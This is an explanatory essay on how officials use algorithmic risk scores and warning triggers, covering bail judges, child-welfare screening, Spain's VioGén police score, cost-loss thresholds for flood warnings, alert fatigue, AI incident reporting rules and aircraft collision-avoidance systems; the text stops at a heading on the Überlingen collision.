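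The better judges were no more experienced than the others and had similar politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race, and reacted more to unrelated cases. According to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, the weaker judges' release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points over the next few work periods after they heard that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges showed no such drop.

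This is strong evidence against unlimited discretion, but bail judges in this city had unusually little information of their own to add. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and rarely asked the defendant anything. A mayor who can see the river has more independent information than these judges did.

It would also be hard to write a rule that lets only the good judges override, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the best 10 percent. A court could train its judges to look at the factors that the better ones use, as the study suggests, or limit everyone's overrides and accept losing some good overrides.

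### Child-welfare screeners and a broken score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for calls to its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will later remove a child from home, and another estimates the chance of a further call about the child. The screener sees the highest score, from 1 to 20, that either model gives any child on the call, and decides whether to send an investigator.

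In 2016 and 2017, the county's default was to investigate calls at the top of the scale. If any child scored 18 or more for removal from home, the call was labelled "mandatory screen-in", and a screener could override the default only with a supervisor's approval. Separate regulations required an investigation of some calls whatever the score, including those about bodily injury or sexual abuse.

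For a time the score was also wrong because a software fault fed incorrect inputs into the models, including zeros where a family did have a record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made.

Screeners sent investigators on only 66 percent of the calls marked mandatory, and on 57 percent of the calls marked that way by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls showing a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, because social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases that should have scored higher, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated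 cases in that range.

These screeners were in a similar position to the mayor with the broken gauge. They had heard the call and could still open the county's records to find the family history that the model had lost. They had also learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt whether screeners who learn the job with the score will work as well without it.

The study mainly judges screeners' decisions against the corrected score, so it shows that they could partly correct a faulty model's errors, but not that they could improve on a working one. No one visited the families whose calls the screeners closed, so the harm they missed is largely unknown. Their error rate on mislabelled calls was also high, at 57 percent, although some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.

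The bail and screening studies are compatible. Judges who overrode a working model mostly made things worse, while screeners who could see the raw records caught some of a faulty model's errors. The two studies support letting officials override a model when they have evidence of bad inputs, such as a failed gauge or a missing record, more than they support letting officials override it whenever they disagree.

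### What advisers and caseworkers add

Some useful information never reaches a database. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who could not walk far because of a medical condition, which no early-warning score would have taken into account. The adviser put together a timetable of classes in nearby rooms, and the student got good grades.

The study used records from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where five specially trained advisers worked with an early-warning system. After cleaning, the data covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings. The researchers paired students with similar records on entry and tested whether the advisers' actions were still linked to later grades or enrolment. They found a link for five of the 20 kinds of action. Those five kinds made up 5,615 of the advisers' 8,385 actions, which is the basis for the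 estimate that two-thirds of the actions were potentially expert.

Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of this kind cannot establish expertise on their own. If students who drew up a degree plan with an adviser got better grades than similar students who didn't, the plan may have helped, or better-organised students may have asked for one. Three of the five actions were associated with worse grades, perhaps because advisers aimed them at students in difficulty, but the records alone can't rule out that the advice did harm. The advisers' notes do show that they used personal and financial information missing from the university's data.

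The researchers had no access to the risk scores, so they could not tell when an adviser had departed from one. The study is evidence that advisers have information that a model lacks, but it doesn't measure how many overrides were successful.

Homelessness caseworkers in St. Louis used no algorithm between 2008 and 2014, so Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, inferred the caseworkers' usual practice by fitting a short decision tree to 34 facts about each household. They counted a placement as an override when it differed from the tree's prediction. By that measure, caseworkers overrode their usual practice in 21.3 percent of placements in emergency shelter or transitional housing, which is scarcer and more intensive.

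Households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing had larger estimated benefits from the move than nearly all randomly chosen groups of the same size. For households that they moved down to a shelter, the estimated effect of the move did not differ significantly from that for random groups. *Discretionary Trees* (2023), an earlier study of homelessness caseworkers, found much the same and suggests that caseworkers were good at identifying people who would gain from more help, but less clearly good at identifying those who could manage with less. However, some of the measured overrides may be errors in the tree, and the benefits are estimates.

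Caseworkers' overrides also depended partly on whether beds were available. When more people had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to move a household down to a shelter. A typical increase in departures was associated with 19 percent lower odds of such a move.

Pokharel and colleagues also work out how a caseworker should use a limited number of overrides. Suppose the caseworker has one override to use in either of two periods. In each period, there is a 50 percent chance that an override would do no good, and otherwise it brings an average gain of 10. Saving the override for the second period is then worth 5 on average, so the caseworker should use it in the first only for a gain of at least 5. If most gains are modest but a few are enormous, the caseworker should wait longer.

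A protocol could also limit the number of overrides. A mayor allowed two a year would hesitate to use one to keep the market open. But a mayor who had used both by July would have to follow a forecast based on a broken gauge in August, so the protocol would need to exempt proven faults from the limit.

### VioGén, the Spanish police score

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007 to decide how much protection the police should give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. The national police and the Civil Guard use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. A New York Times investigation carried by The Star reported 92,000 active cases in 2024.

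An officer interviews the woman, checks documents, speaks to witnesses and then fills in a questionnaire, which had 35 questions at the time of the investigation. The questions cover, for example, whether the violence has escalated in the past six months, whether the man abuses drugs or alcohol, and whether the woman has told him that she wants to leave. Some answers, such as signs that he is jealous or suicidal, count for more than others. The police repeat the assessment later because the danger changes.

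Until 2025 the result was one of five levels: negligible (officially "not appreciated"), low, medium, high or extreme. The level determines what the police do, which at the lower levels is mainly follow-up calls. Women at higher levels get patrols near their home and access to a shelter, and officers monitor the man's movements. At the extreme level, police guard the woman around the clock. Spain's Interior Ministry (2025) describes the measures for each level as compulsory.

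The system therefore binds the police in two ways. Officers must carry out the measures attached to the risk level once it is set, and they may raise that level but not lower it. The police manual, *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), describes the assessment as a help to the professional who makes the decision.

Evidence from American parole gives some support to one-way rules. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, used the random assignment of parole officers to people near the score cutoffs between levels of supervision. When officers moved someone to a higher level than the algorithm recommended, reoffending fell, which is a reason not to forbid upward overrides. This doesn't prove that the officers picked the right people, since closer supervision might have reduced reoffending among anyone who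 got it.

### Low scores and killings

Spanish officers rarely use their power to raise a score. Officials told the New York Times that officers accept the model's score about 95 percent of the time. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, attributes the same figure to an audit by the Eticas Foundation, which examines algorithms. The figure seems to come originally from a 2014 study, so it is weak evidence of how officers behave now.

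Overrides should be judged by whether officers catch the score's dangerous errors, and the record of killings suggests that they often haven't. A high rate of agreement with the score isn't bad in itself. If the score were right 95 percent of the time and officers changed the other 5 percent, every final decision would be right.

Between 2007 and the 2024 investigation, current or former partners killed 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. The ministry refused to disclose the women's scores, so The New York Times reviewed reports that a Spanish judicial agency published in most years from 2010 to 2022. The reports gave the scores of 98 women who were later killed, 55 of whom VioGén had rated at negligible or low risk.

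Several later texts, including Sanz Gallardo's article, mistakenly give this as 55 of 247, or 22 percent of all the killings, which makes the system look better than it should. The correct proportion is 56 percent of the killings with a known score.

Still, most of the victims had low scores because most women did, so the 56 percent figure doesn't show that the score is useless. About 83 percent of active cases were in the low groups. If that share was similar in earlier years, then 83 percent of the women accounted for 56 percent of the killings, and the remaining 17 percent for 44 percent. On that rough calculation, a woman at medium risk or above was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman in the low groups.

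The real difference may be larger, because the women with high scores also had patrols and shelters, which presumably saved some of them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without that protection. The ministry also objects that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner.

The low base rate of killings limits what any score could do. The ministry says that about 0.03 percent of 814,000 reported victims were later killed. It also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent since 2007, and credits VioGén. Without a comparison group, no one can say how much of that fall the system caused, and the government has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

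### How a low score becomes a reason to do nothing

Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. VioGén put her at negligible risk. The next day, she went to court with a black eye and asked for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband stabbed her to death about a month later.

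Lobna Hemid reported her husband near Madrid in January 2022 and told police that he punched her regularly. Her risk score was low. According to the New York Times, police wrote in a report that she was tired and wanted to go home, and neighbours who had heard her screams said the police never interviewed them. She got a restraining order, which relatives say her husband largely ignored. Her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, and the lawyer told him that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after she reported him.

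A woman the newspaper calls Luz had the opposite experience. She got several low scores because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell local officers everything. After a specialist lawyer helped her give a full account, her risk level rose to extreme and the police protected her day and night.

Under VioGén's rules, a high score obliges the police to act, and officers cannot lower it. A low score requires little of them, but it doesn't prevent anyone from doing more. The judge could have granted the order, and the police could have interviewed Hemid's neighbours. In practice, people treated the absence of a warning as evidence of safety, which the designers of the one-way override evidently did not intend.

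Psychologists use the term automation bias for the general tendency to follow a machine's output despite information that contradicts it. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish acting on a wrong alert from failing to act because no alert came. Officers who leave a mistaken low score unchanged make the second kind of error. Sanz Gallardo argues that the risk level anchors the officer's view of the case, so later signs of danger seem less serious.

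Blame probably matters too. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision maker who treats a recommendation as a default and has something to lose by departing from it, like a doctor who fears the consequences of ignoring a recommended procedure. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright explains this by suggesting that judges expected less blame for a mistake, because they could point to the algorithm if the defendant reoffended.

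A Spanish officer is in a similar position. Raising a score means giving a reason and creating work for colleagues. Leaving it alone is safe for the officer unless the woman is attacked, and even then the officer has followed the system. The Allegheny screeners had the opposite incentive at the top of the scale, where they needed a supervisor's approval to close a case but not to investigate it. But they also investigated about 30 percent of the calls with the lowest scores, so staff do not always treat a low score as an instruction not to act.

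Staffing explains some of the difference. A Civil Guard commander in Seville told the New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive in the province every day and that protecting every victim would be impossible. In some places, one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. When police can't protect everyone, a low score helps them decide who gets less protection. Some officers may doubt a low score but accept it because they have no patrol to send. As in St. Louis, how officials use their discretion depends on what is available.

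The courts have not accepted the score as a full excuse. On 30 September 2020, the Audiencia Nacional, a Spanish national court, held the state liable in a case that matches Escarraman's in date and facts. *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021) treats it as a case of defective control over the risk assessment of a woman who never received a protection order. The court ordered the Interior Ministry to pay compensation for what *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres* (Estévez Mendoza) describes as a miscalculation. The ruling gives the ministry a reason to improve the system, but it is a weaker incentive for individual officers because the ministry had to pay and the judgment came four years after the killing.

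### The 2025 reform

In January 2025 the ministry replaced the software with VioGén 2 and the rules with Protocol 2025, which is set out in *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (Spain's Interior Ministry, 2025).

The most visible change is the removal of the "not appreciated" level. Every case now starts at low or above, and the protocol divides the low level according to whether a court order is in force. Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy reported that Navarre had 1,956 active cases in February 2025, of which 791 were "not appreciated", 781 were low and only 29 were high.

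Judges can no longer cite a score that sounds like a finding of no risk. But the new label won't protect anyone unless the measures change too, and four in five of the Navarre cases would still be at the bottom of the scale.

The reform also requires officers to wait longer before reassessing women the system rates as higher risk, so that their risk level and protection don't drop suddenly. This strengthens the part of VioGén that already worked best, but it will also keep some patrols outside homes where the danger has passed, making them unavailable to others.

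Other changes deal with missing information. VioGén 2 has new questions and recalibrated algorithms, and draws on more databases, including those of the prisons, the courts and the electronic tracking system for offenders. More data should help when a man has a record, but it would have done little for Hemid, who had never reported her husband before. Sanz Gallardo describes a change that would have been more useful to her, a requirement that officers collect information about the woman's circumstances in the interview and not just answers to the standard questions.

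There seem to be no published figures yet on whether officers raise scores more often under the new protocol, or whether fewer women with low scores come to harm. The reform is a reasonable response to known failures, but its effectiveness is unproven until such figures exist.

Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggests that people record their own decision before they see the machine's. An officer who had already written "high" would find it harder to accept "low" without comment, and the police would have a record of every disagreement. Under the one-way rule, the higher of the two levels could then apply automatically. This would create more high-level cases, some of them false alarms, and leave fewer officers for each.

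The police could also raise the level of a few hundred randomly chosen women with low scores each year and compare them with the rest. Killings are too rare to show a difference, but about 14 percent of women at low risk report further harm, which is common enough to measure. The results would show how much women with low scores would benefit from more protection.

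## Where to set the trigger, and what false alarms cost

Anyone who sets a trigger faces the same trade-off as the Spanish police. A lower trigger catches more real harms but causes more false alarms. Forecasters have a standard rule for choosing the level, and following it often means acting on warnings that will probably turn out to be false.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting on a warning costs C, whether or not the harm follows, and that acting avoids a loss of L if it does. If the chance of the harm is p, a town that does nothing will lose p × L on average. Acting is worthwhile when that is more than the cost:

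act if p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) give an example in which a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, so it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss exceeds 10 percent. In the earlier example, where a $1 million evacuation would prevent $1.5 million of harm, the threshold was 67 percent, so the mayor could reasonably decide not to evacuate at 60 percent.

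Suppose the river floods in 10 of 1,000 weeks, and the town's model raises the alarm for 9 of those floods. It also raises the alarm in 5 percent of the 990 weeks without a flood, which makes 49.5 false alarms on average. Only 9 of the 58.5 alarms, or about 15 percent, are true. Most are false because weeks without a flood are 99 times as common as weeks with one.

The table shows what different policies would cost the town over the 1,000 weeks if a flood does $40 million of damage and acting prevents all of it.

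| Policy | Total if acting costs $2 million | Total if acting costs $8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | $400 million | $400 million |
| Obey every alarm | $157 million | $508 million |
| Obey only the strong alarms | $184 million | $256 million |
| Act on a perfect forecast | $20 million | $80 million |

At $2 million, the threshold is 2/40, or 5 percent. Each alarm has a 15 percent chance of being right, so the town should act on every one, even though most are false. It spends $117 million on responses and loses $40 million in the flood the model missed.

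At $8 million, the threshold is 20 percent, and an ordinary alarm falls below it. Obeying every alarm costs $108 million more than never acting, so a mandate would do harm.

The town could also keep the mandate and raise the trigger. Suppose the model gives probabilities, and 12 of the alarms are strong, with 6 of those followed by a flood. Obeying only the strong alarms misses three more floods than obeying every alarm, but at $8 million a response it cuts the total to $256 million. At $2 million a response, the weaker alarms are still worth obeying, so raising the trigger would be a mistake.

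The right trigger also depends on how often floods occur. In a drier town that floods once in 1,000 weeks, less than 2 percent of alarms would be correct, even if the model had the same detection and false-alarm rates. At $2 million a response, that town would still spend about $102 million to avoid an average of $36 million in losses. A national law with a single trigger could therefore suit one of these towns and harm the other.

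A drafter can adjust the trigger only if the forecast comes with a probability. Weather centres get one by running a model many times from slightly different starting points and counting the runs that produce the event. Palmer and Richardson compared a set of runs like this with a single detailed forecast for summer rain over Europe in 2014. The single forecast was no better than a decision based on the base rate alone for users whose cost of acting was very low or very high relative to the loss. The set of runs was useful to a much wider range of users.

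### What the rule leaves out

Acting rarely prevents all the harm, so L should include only the loss that acting avoids. A flood evacuation, for example, saves people but not their houses. If the $2 million evacuation prevented a quarter of the $40 million loss, the threshold would rise from 5 to 20 percent, and the town should no longer obey every alarm.

The rule also adds up costs and benefits regardless of how they are distributed. The market traders may pay for most of the false alarms while the families in the low streets get most of the protection. Compensating the traders would make the burden fairer, but it wouldn't change the threshold.

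Some losses are hard to express as numbers. Palmer and Richardson include human suffering in the loss, and acknowledge that this assumes it can be given a numerical value. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) shows how much such values affect warnings. Its model weighs lost lives and rebuilding costs against traffic disruption to determine whether to warn that a bridge may fail. Giving more weight to the collapse leads to earlier warnings and more false alarms, while giving more weight to traffic leads to fewer closures. A legislature makes the same trade-off when it sets a trigger, even if its members never discuss what value to assign to a life.

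The simple rule also treats each event separately, but a second flood may do more damage because the town hasn't recovered from the first. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* finds that assumptions about compounding losses can change which forecasting system is more valuable. For some southern European cities, a model that catches more events is better when protection is cheap relative to the potential loss.

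### Whether people stop heeding warnings

The river town's residents would see five or six false alarms for every correct one. If they stop believing the evacuation orders and stay home, the mandate would still make the mayor issue them, but the orders would no longer avoid the loss that justified the trigger.

Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers lose an hour's work worth $60 by running up the hill, and a wolf would kill $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of one is above 10 percent. Up to 90 percent of his alarms may then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

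To include such villagers in the calculation, Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate, q, the chance that people act on a warning:

expected cost after a warning = q × C + (1 − q) × p × L

If q never changes, the best threshold is still C / L, because non-compliance reduces the costs and benefits of warning in the same proportion. If false alarms lower q, the best threshold rises. The simplest version assumes that compliance equals the threshold, so a 30 percent threshold gets 30 percent compliance, and that every forecast probability is equally common. When acting costs almost nothing compared with the loss, the best threshold in this version is about 58 percent, whereas C / L would be near zero. That is close to the 60 percent that Britain's severe weather service used for its early warnings at the time.

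This is a possible but limited defence of a high trigger. In the model, when events were rare and the public was very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold above C / L reduced expected costs by less than 5 percent, because people responded only to near-certain forecasts and hardly any forecasts were that certain. Roulston and Smith also say the real link between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood.

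Research on how people actually respond to false alarms is mixed. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) says that false alarms generally don't make people less responsive, as long as they understand the basis for the warning. But UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that warnings for hazards with many false alarms gradually become less effective at prompting early action. PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms contributed to people ignoring weather warnings.

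A survey of 997 people in Kyushu, Japan, may help explain the disagreement. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* found no significant link between how often a municipality's flood warnings had been false and how often residents thought they had been. But residents who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. The effect was weaker among those who felt positive about a false alarm, for example because they were pleased that no flood had come. A survey can't show whether distrust kept people at home or whether people who stayed at home blamed the warnings afterwards. Still, it suggests that a town that reduced its false alarms might not gain much trust unless residents noticed the improvement.

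### Alert fatigue among professionals

Hospitals have much more data on repeated warnings, because their software records each time a doctor dismisses one. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites research in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system. One large academic hospital introduced a system that averaged 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92 percent of the alerts clinically insignificant, so the hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75 percent fewer.

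A high override rate can reflect good judgment, though it is often taken as proof of alert fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to warnings as they become more frequent. If 92 percent of alerts don't matter, a careful doctor should dismiss about 92 percent of them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* makes a similar point, that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that dismissing alerts can become a habit, leading doctors to dismiss the few that matter as well.

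*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* summarises a study of British hospitals that provides some direct evidence of fatigue. In the study, nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied on nurses' own reports from a single point in time, so busier wards could explain part of the difference.

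Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model two reasons why an official might respond less to warnings. The official may run out of capacity as high-risk flags become more frequent, or may lose trust after seeing the model make mistakes. They explored these models by simulation, using data from a trial involving one judge. Lowering the trigger produces more flags, so officials who followed nearly every warning in a pilot may then follow a smaller share. A mandate would deal with lost trust by removing the official's choice, but it would not deal with a lack of capacity.

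### Staged triggers and cheap first steps

A town can respond to an alarm in two stages. Suppose each alarm requires only $200,000 of preparation, such as putting bus drivers on call, and the $8 million evacuation starts only if the next day's forecast confirms the threat. If the second forecast confirms 8 of the 9 floods and wrongly confirms 10 of the false alarms, the total cost is about $236 million, compared with $508 million for evacuating at every alarm. But waiting for the second forecast uses up a day of lead time, so this works only if the remaining time is enough to get everyone out.

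*Forecasting hazards, averting disasters* (Wilkinson, Weingärtner and colleagues, 2018) reviewed more than 25 early-action schemes, many of which worked in stages. The World Food Programme's schemes began with checking weather gauges and updating emergency plans, and left evacuation until the danger was clearer. The early steps are called low-regret actions because they are useful even if the disaster doesn't come. Some schemes could also stop before incurring large costs if later forecasts fell below the threshold.

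The schemes differed in how much they left to last-minute judgement. The Red Cross had experts review its triggers beforehand and then released money automatically. The Start Network, a group of aid charities, relied on expert opinion each time. When Hurricane Irma approached in 2017, its members started talking a week before landfall, but uncertainty about where the storm would hit delayed action. Several people interviewed for the review still wanted human judgement in the process, to follow a changing crisis and choose the right response. A staged protocol can accommodate both views by making the cheap first steps automatic and requiring a human to confirm the expensive ones.

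*Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Uganda Red Cross chose which actions to take when a flood was forecast. Disaster managers said how many times out of ten they would accept acting in vain. About a quarter would not accept a single needless evacuation, partly because of the political and reputational damage, so the team dropped evacuation. The managers accepted acting in vain about half the time for handing out water-purification tablets, digging drainage trenches and moving food to high ground.

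Taken literally, that limit implies that the actions prevent losses worth only twice their cost. This seems low for tablets that might prevent a disease outbreak, and the managers may have been thinking of their reputations or of a small fund that a false alarm would drain.

In the Ugandan scheme, the count of false alarms also depended on how long each action stayed useful. A trench lasts about 90 days, so it is still useful if a flood comes two weeks late. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues therefore counted an action as in vain only if no flood came during its useful life, and they didn't let the trigger set off the same action again until that period had ended.

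Many weather services use colour-coded warnings, and a protocol can attach a different action to each colour. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, show how to define the levels so that two forecasters with the same forecast issue the same warning. In their example for Sydney, the forecaster estimates the chance that a day's rain will exceed 100, 150 and 200 millimetres. Each chance falls into one of four bands, and a grid shows whether that band, at that amount of rain, calls for no warning or a yellow, orange or red one. A 66 percent chance of more than 100 millimetres gives an orange warning. If the three amounts give different results, the forecaster issues the most severe.

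How the grid defines its categories can change which warnings it produces. Suppose it treated moderate, severe and extreme rain as separate outcomes and gave no warning below 10 percent. A 9 percent chance of each would produce no warning, despite a 27 percent chance of dangerous rain overall, while an 11 percent chance of moderate rain alone would produce a yellow warning. Taggart and Wilke avoid this by counting severe rain as "moderate or worse". Their grid can also change with lead time, so the same threat can lead to a higher warning as it gets closer.

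### Expiry dates and retesting

A trigger is based on past forecasts and floods, and both the river and the model can change. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, notes that a threshold chosen from past performance may be less useful in practice if conditions change or the original sample was too small.

In Uganda, the project area had only one river gauge, with about five and a half years of readings to compare with the forecasts. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues resampled the data 10,000 times to see how much the results depended on chance. With a trigger of 30 percent, there was a 24 percent chance that the Red Cross's true rate of acting in vain was above half. Because so few floods were on record, raising the trigger to 70 percent only reduced that chance to 18 percent.

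An expiry date makes somebody review the trigger. Welthungerhilfe (2025), a German aid group, published a flood plan for Numan, in north-eastern Nigeria, that is valid only until April 2026. A law could likewise make a trigger lapse after a set number of years unless the agency has retested it. But a busy agency might miss the date and leave a town with no trigger as the flood season starts, so the old trigger should probably stay in force until a new one replaces it.

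Model updates need their own test because they can change how often officials must act, even if nobody changes the rule. If a new version gives 60 percent where the old one gave 40, a 50 percent trigger will require action more often. Taggart and Wilke provide a way to score warnings against what happened that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their honest probabilities. An agency could use it to score the old and new versions on the same past storms before the new one takes legal effect.

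### Machine-learned forecasts as triggers

Aid agencies already use machine-learned flood forecasts to decide when to send money. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, uses river flood forecasts from Google's Flood Hub. In Kogi State, Nigeria, in 2024, its threshold for paying was a forecast that 20 percent of a community's area would flood, and staff checked the forecasts against residents' observations of the water. GiveDirectly enrolled 38,000 people in advance and paid 3,250 of them early. Enrolling people first was cheap and let the charity wait to see which villages were in danger before it paid.

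GiveDirectly's 2022 pilot enrolled too few people and could pay only after major flooding had begun. The organisation also learned that small differences in geography could matter between neighbouring communities. These differences are a source of basis risk that a more accurate river forecast alone won't remove. NetHope's *AI Supported Triggers for Cash Transfers, GiveDirectly* (2025) also stresses local knowledge and continuous calibration. There is still little evidence on how much the early cash helps. According to The Xylom, GiveDirectly planned a randomised trial in northern Bangladesh for 2026, covering more than 100,000 families.

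A larger scheme started in 2025 on the Benue River in Nigeria's Adamawa State. Its triggers draw on Flood Hub and GloFAS, a European system that feeds weather forecasts into a model of river flow. Anticipation Hub (2025), a platform for agencies that act on forecasts, reported that the thresholds were reached on 7 September and that Nigeria's water and weather agencies confirmed the forecasts. Two UN-run funds then released $7 million. More than 83,500 people had received cash within 72 hours, according to *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (Anticipation Hub, 2025).

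WFP attributes the September decision to a GloFAS forecast of at least 3,132 cubic metres of water per second within five days. Google's machine-learned forecast may therefore not have been decisive, although Google presents the scheme as an example of its river forecasts in use. Five days is well short of the 14 to 20 days WFP says the framework specifies. WFP reported that floods affected 112 local government areas across the region, while the scheme operated in four. Participants in the November review asked for better-designed triggers. Their count of people reached doesn't measure how much harm the money prevented.

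### When definitions or data are missing

AI incidents are harder to define and measure than floods, but governments are now writing triggers for them. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, require developers to report certain serious incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested whether such rules would catch the cases they are meant for.

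They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, including whether AI helped cause it, how severe the harm was and whether it could spread across borders. They applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, asking at each step what evidence was available and when. Five incidents qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for no further action. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude.

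Other cases exposed missing definitions. Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might rate as a moderate harm, so assessing incidents one by one would miss how large the problem was. Gomez and colleagues added a step that groups related incidents, as EU rules for banks' computer failures already do. Even then, the severity scale had no good description of lost dignity or psychological distress. The study lists the case as escalated, but also reports that it did not reach the required level in any single category of harm against the scale's numerical descriptions, so the result seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement.

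A definition can also be impossible to apply in time. The EU Act covers infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which a developer can't observe directly during an emergency. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand. SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, are clear but leave out many serious incidents.

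Sometimes the person who must apply the trigger lacks the data needed to apply it. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer may detect the theft but never see what the thieves do with the weights. Gomez and colleagues read SB 53 as requiring a report of such a theft only once it has caused injury, death or property damage. That trigger comes late, as bank capital ratios often do, and the developer may never learn that it has been met. Gomez and colleagues propose that some events, including weight theft, should trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm, just as countries must report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

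In one of the discarded cases, OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities before that user carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded the case because AI had not helped cause the attack. This fits their definition of an AI incident, but it leaves them with no trigger for a failure to pass on a warning.

The study is small, and the team that designed the criteria also judged the results, so it is better evidence of how triggers can fail than of how often they fail.

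A trigger is hardest to set when the harm has no starting point. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that fired whenever such harm existed would fire every week, and people would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues recommend triggering on an unusual rise above a baseline, as banks do with fraud losses. That requires agreed definitions and continuous data, most of which only the developers hold, so for now each company in effect sets its own baseline.

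## Alerts that must be obeyed in aircraft, trains, reactors and hospitals

Pilots, railways, nuclear plants and hospitals all follow rules that prescribe a response to an alarm. These rules are natural models for requiring a mayor to act on a flood forecast, but how well the comparison holds depends on who has to act, how long they have, how much harm a false alarm does and whether the action can be undone.

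| Alarm | Who or what acts | Time to act | Cost of a false alarm | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning in a cockpit | The pilots | About 5 seconds | A few hundred feet of detour | Yes, in about a minute |
| Earthquake alert on a railway | The brakes | Seconds | A delay | Yes, after a track check |
| Reactor fault | The control rods | Seconds | Lost electricity, often a day or more of it | Yes, by restarting |
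| High early-warning score on a ward | Nurses, then doctors | Minutes to an hour | Staff time | Mostly |
| Suspected sepsis | Doctors | Three hours | Needless antibiotics and fluids | Partly |
| Missile attack warning | Officers, then political leaders | Minutes | Possibly a nuclear war | No |
| Flood forecast | A mayor | Hours to days | A day's trade, and some risk to frail patients | Partly |

### How aircraft avoid each other

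Large airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which uses radio replies from nearby aircraft to detect whether one is getting dangerously close. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) requires such a system on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or are allowed to carry more than 19 passengers. TCAS needs no equipment on the ground, so it still works when air traffic control has made a mistake.

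The first alert is a voice calling "traffic, traffic". Pilots look for the other aircraft and get ready to manoeuvre, but must not do so yet. If the danger remains, the system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". This comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, depending on altitude. When both aircraft have the system, the two units exchange messages so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". If both units select the same direction at once, a tie-break makes one of them switch.

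The instructions come in pairs, so each crew's safety depends on what the other crew does. Suppose two aircraft start at the same height, and a crew that obeys moves 500 feet up or down in 20 seconds. If both obey, they end up 1,000 feet apart. If one obeys and the other moves 500 feet in the opposite direction to its instruction, they are still at the same height.

### The Überlingen collision

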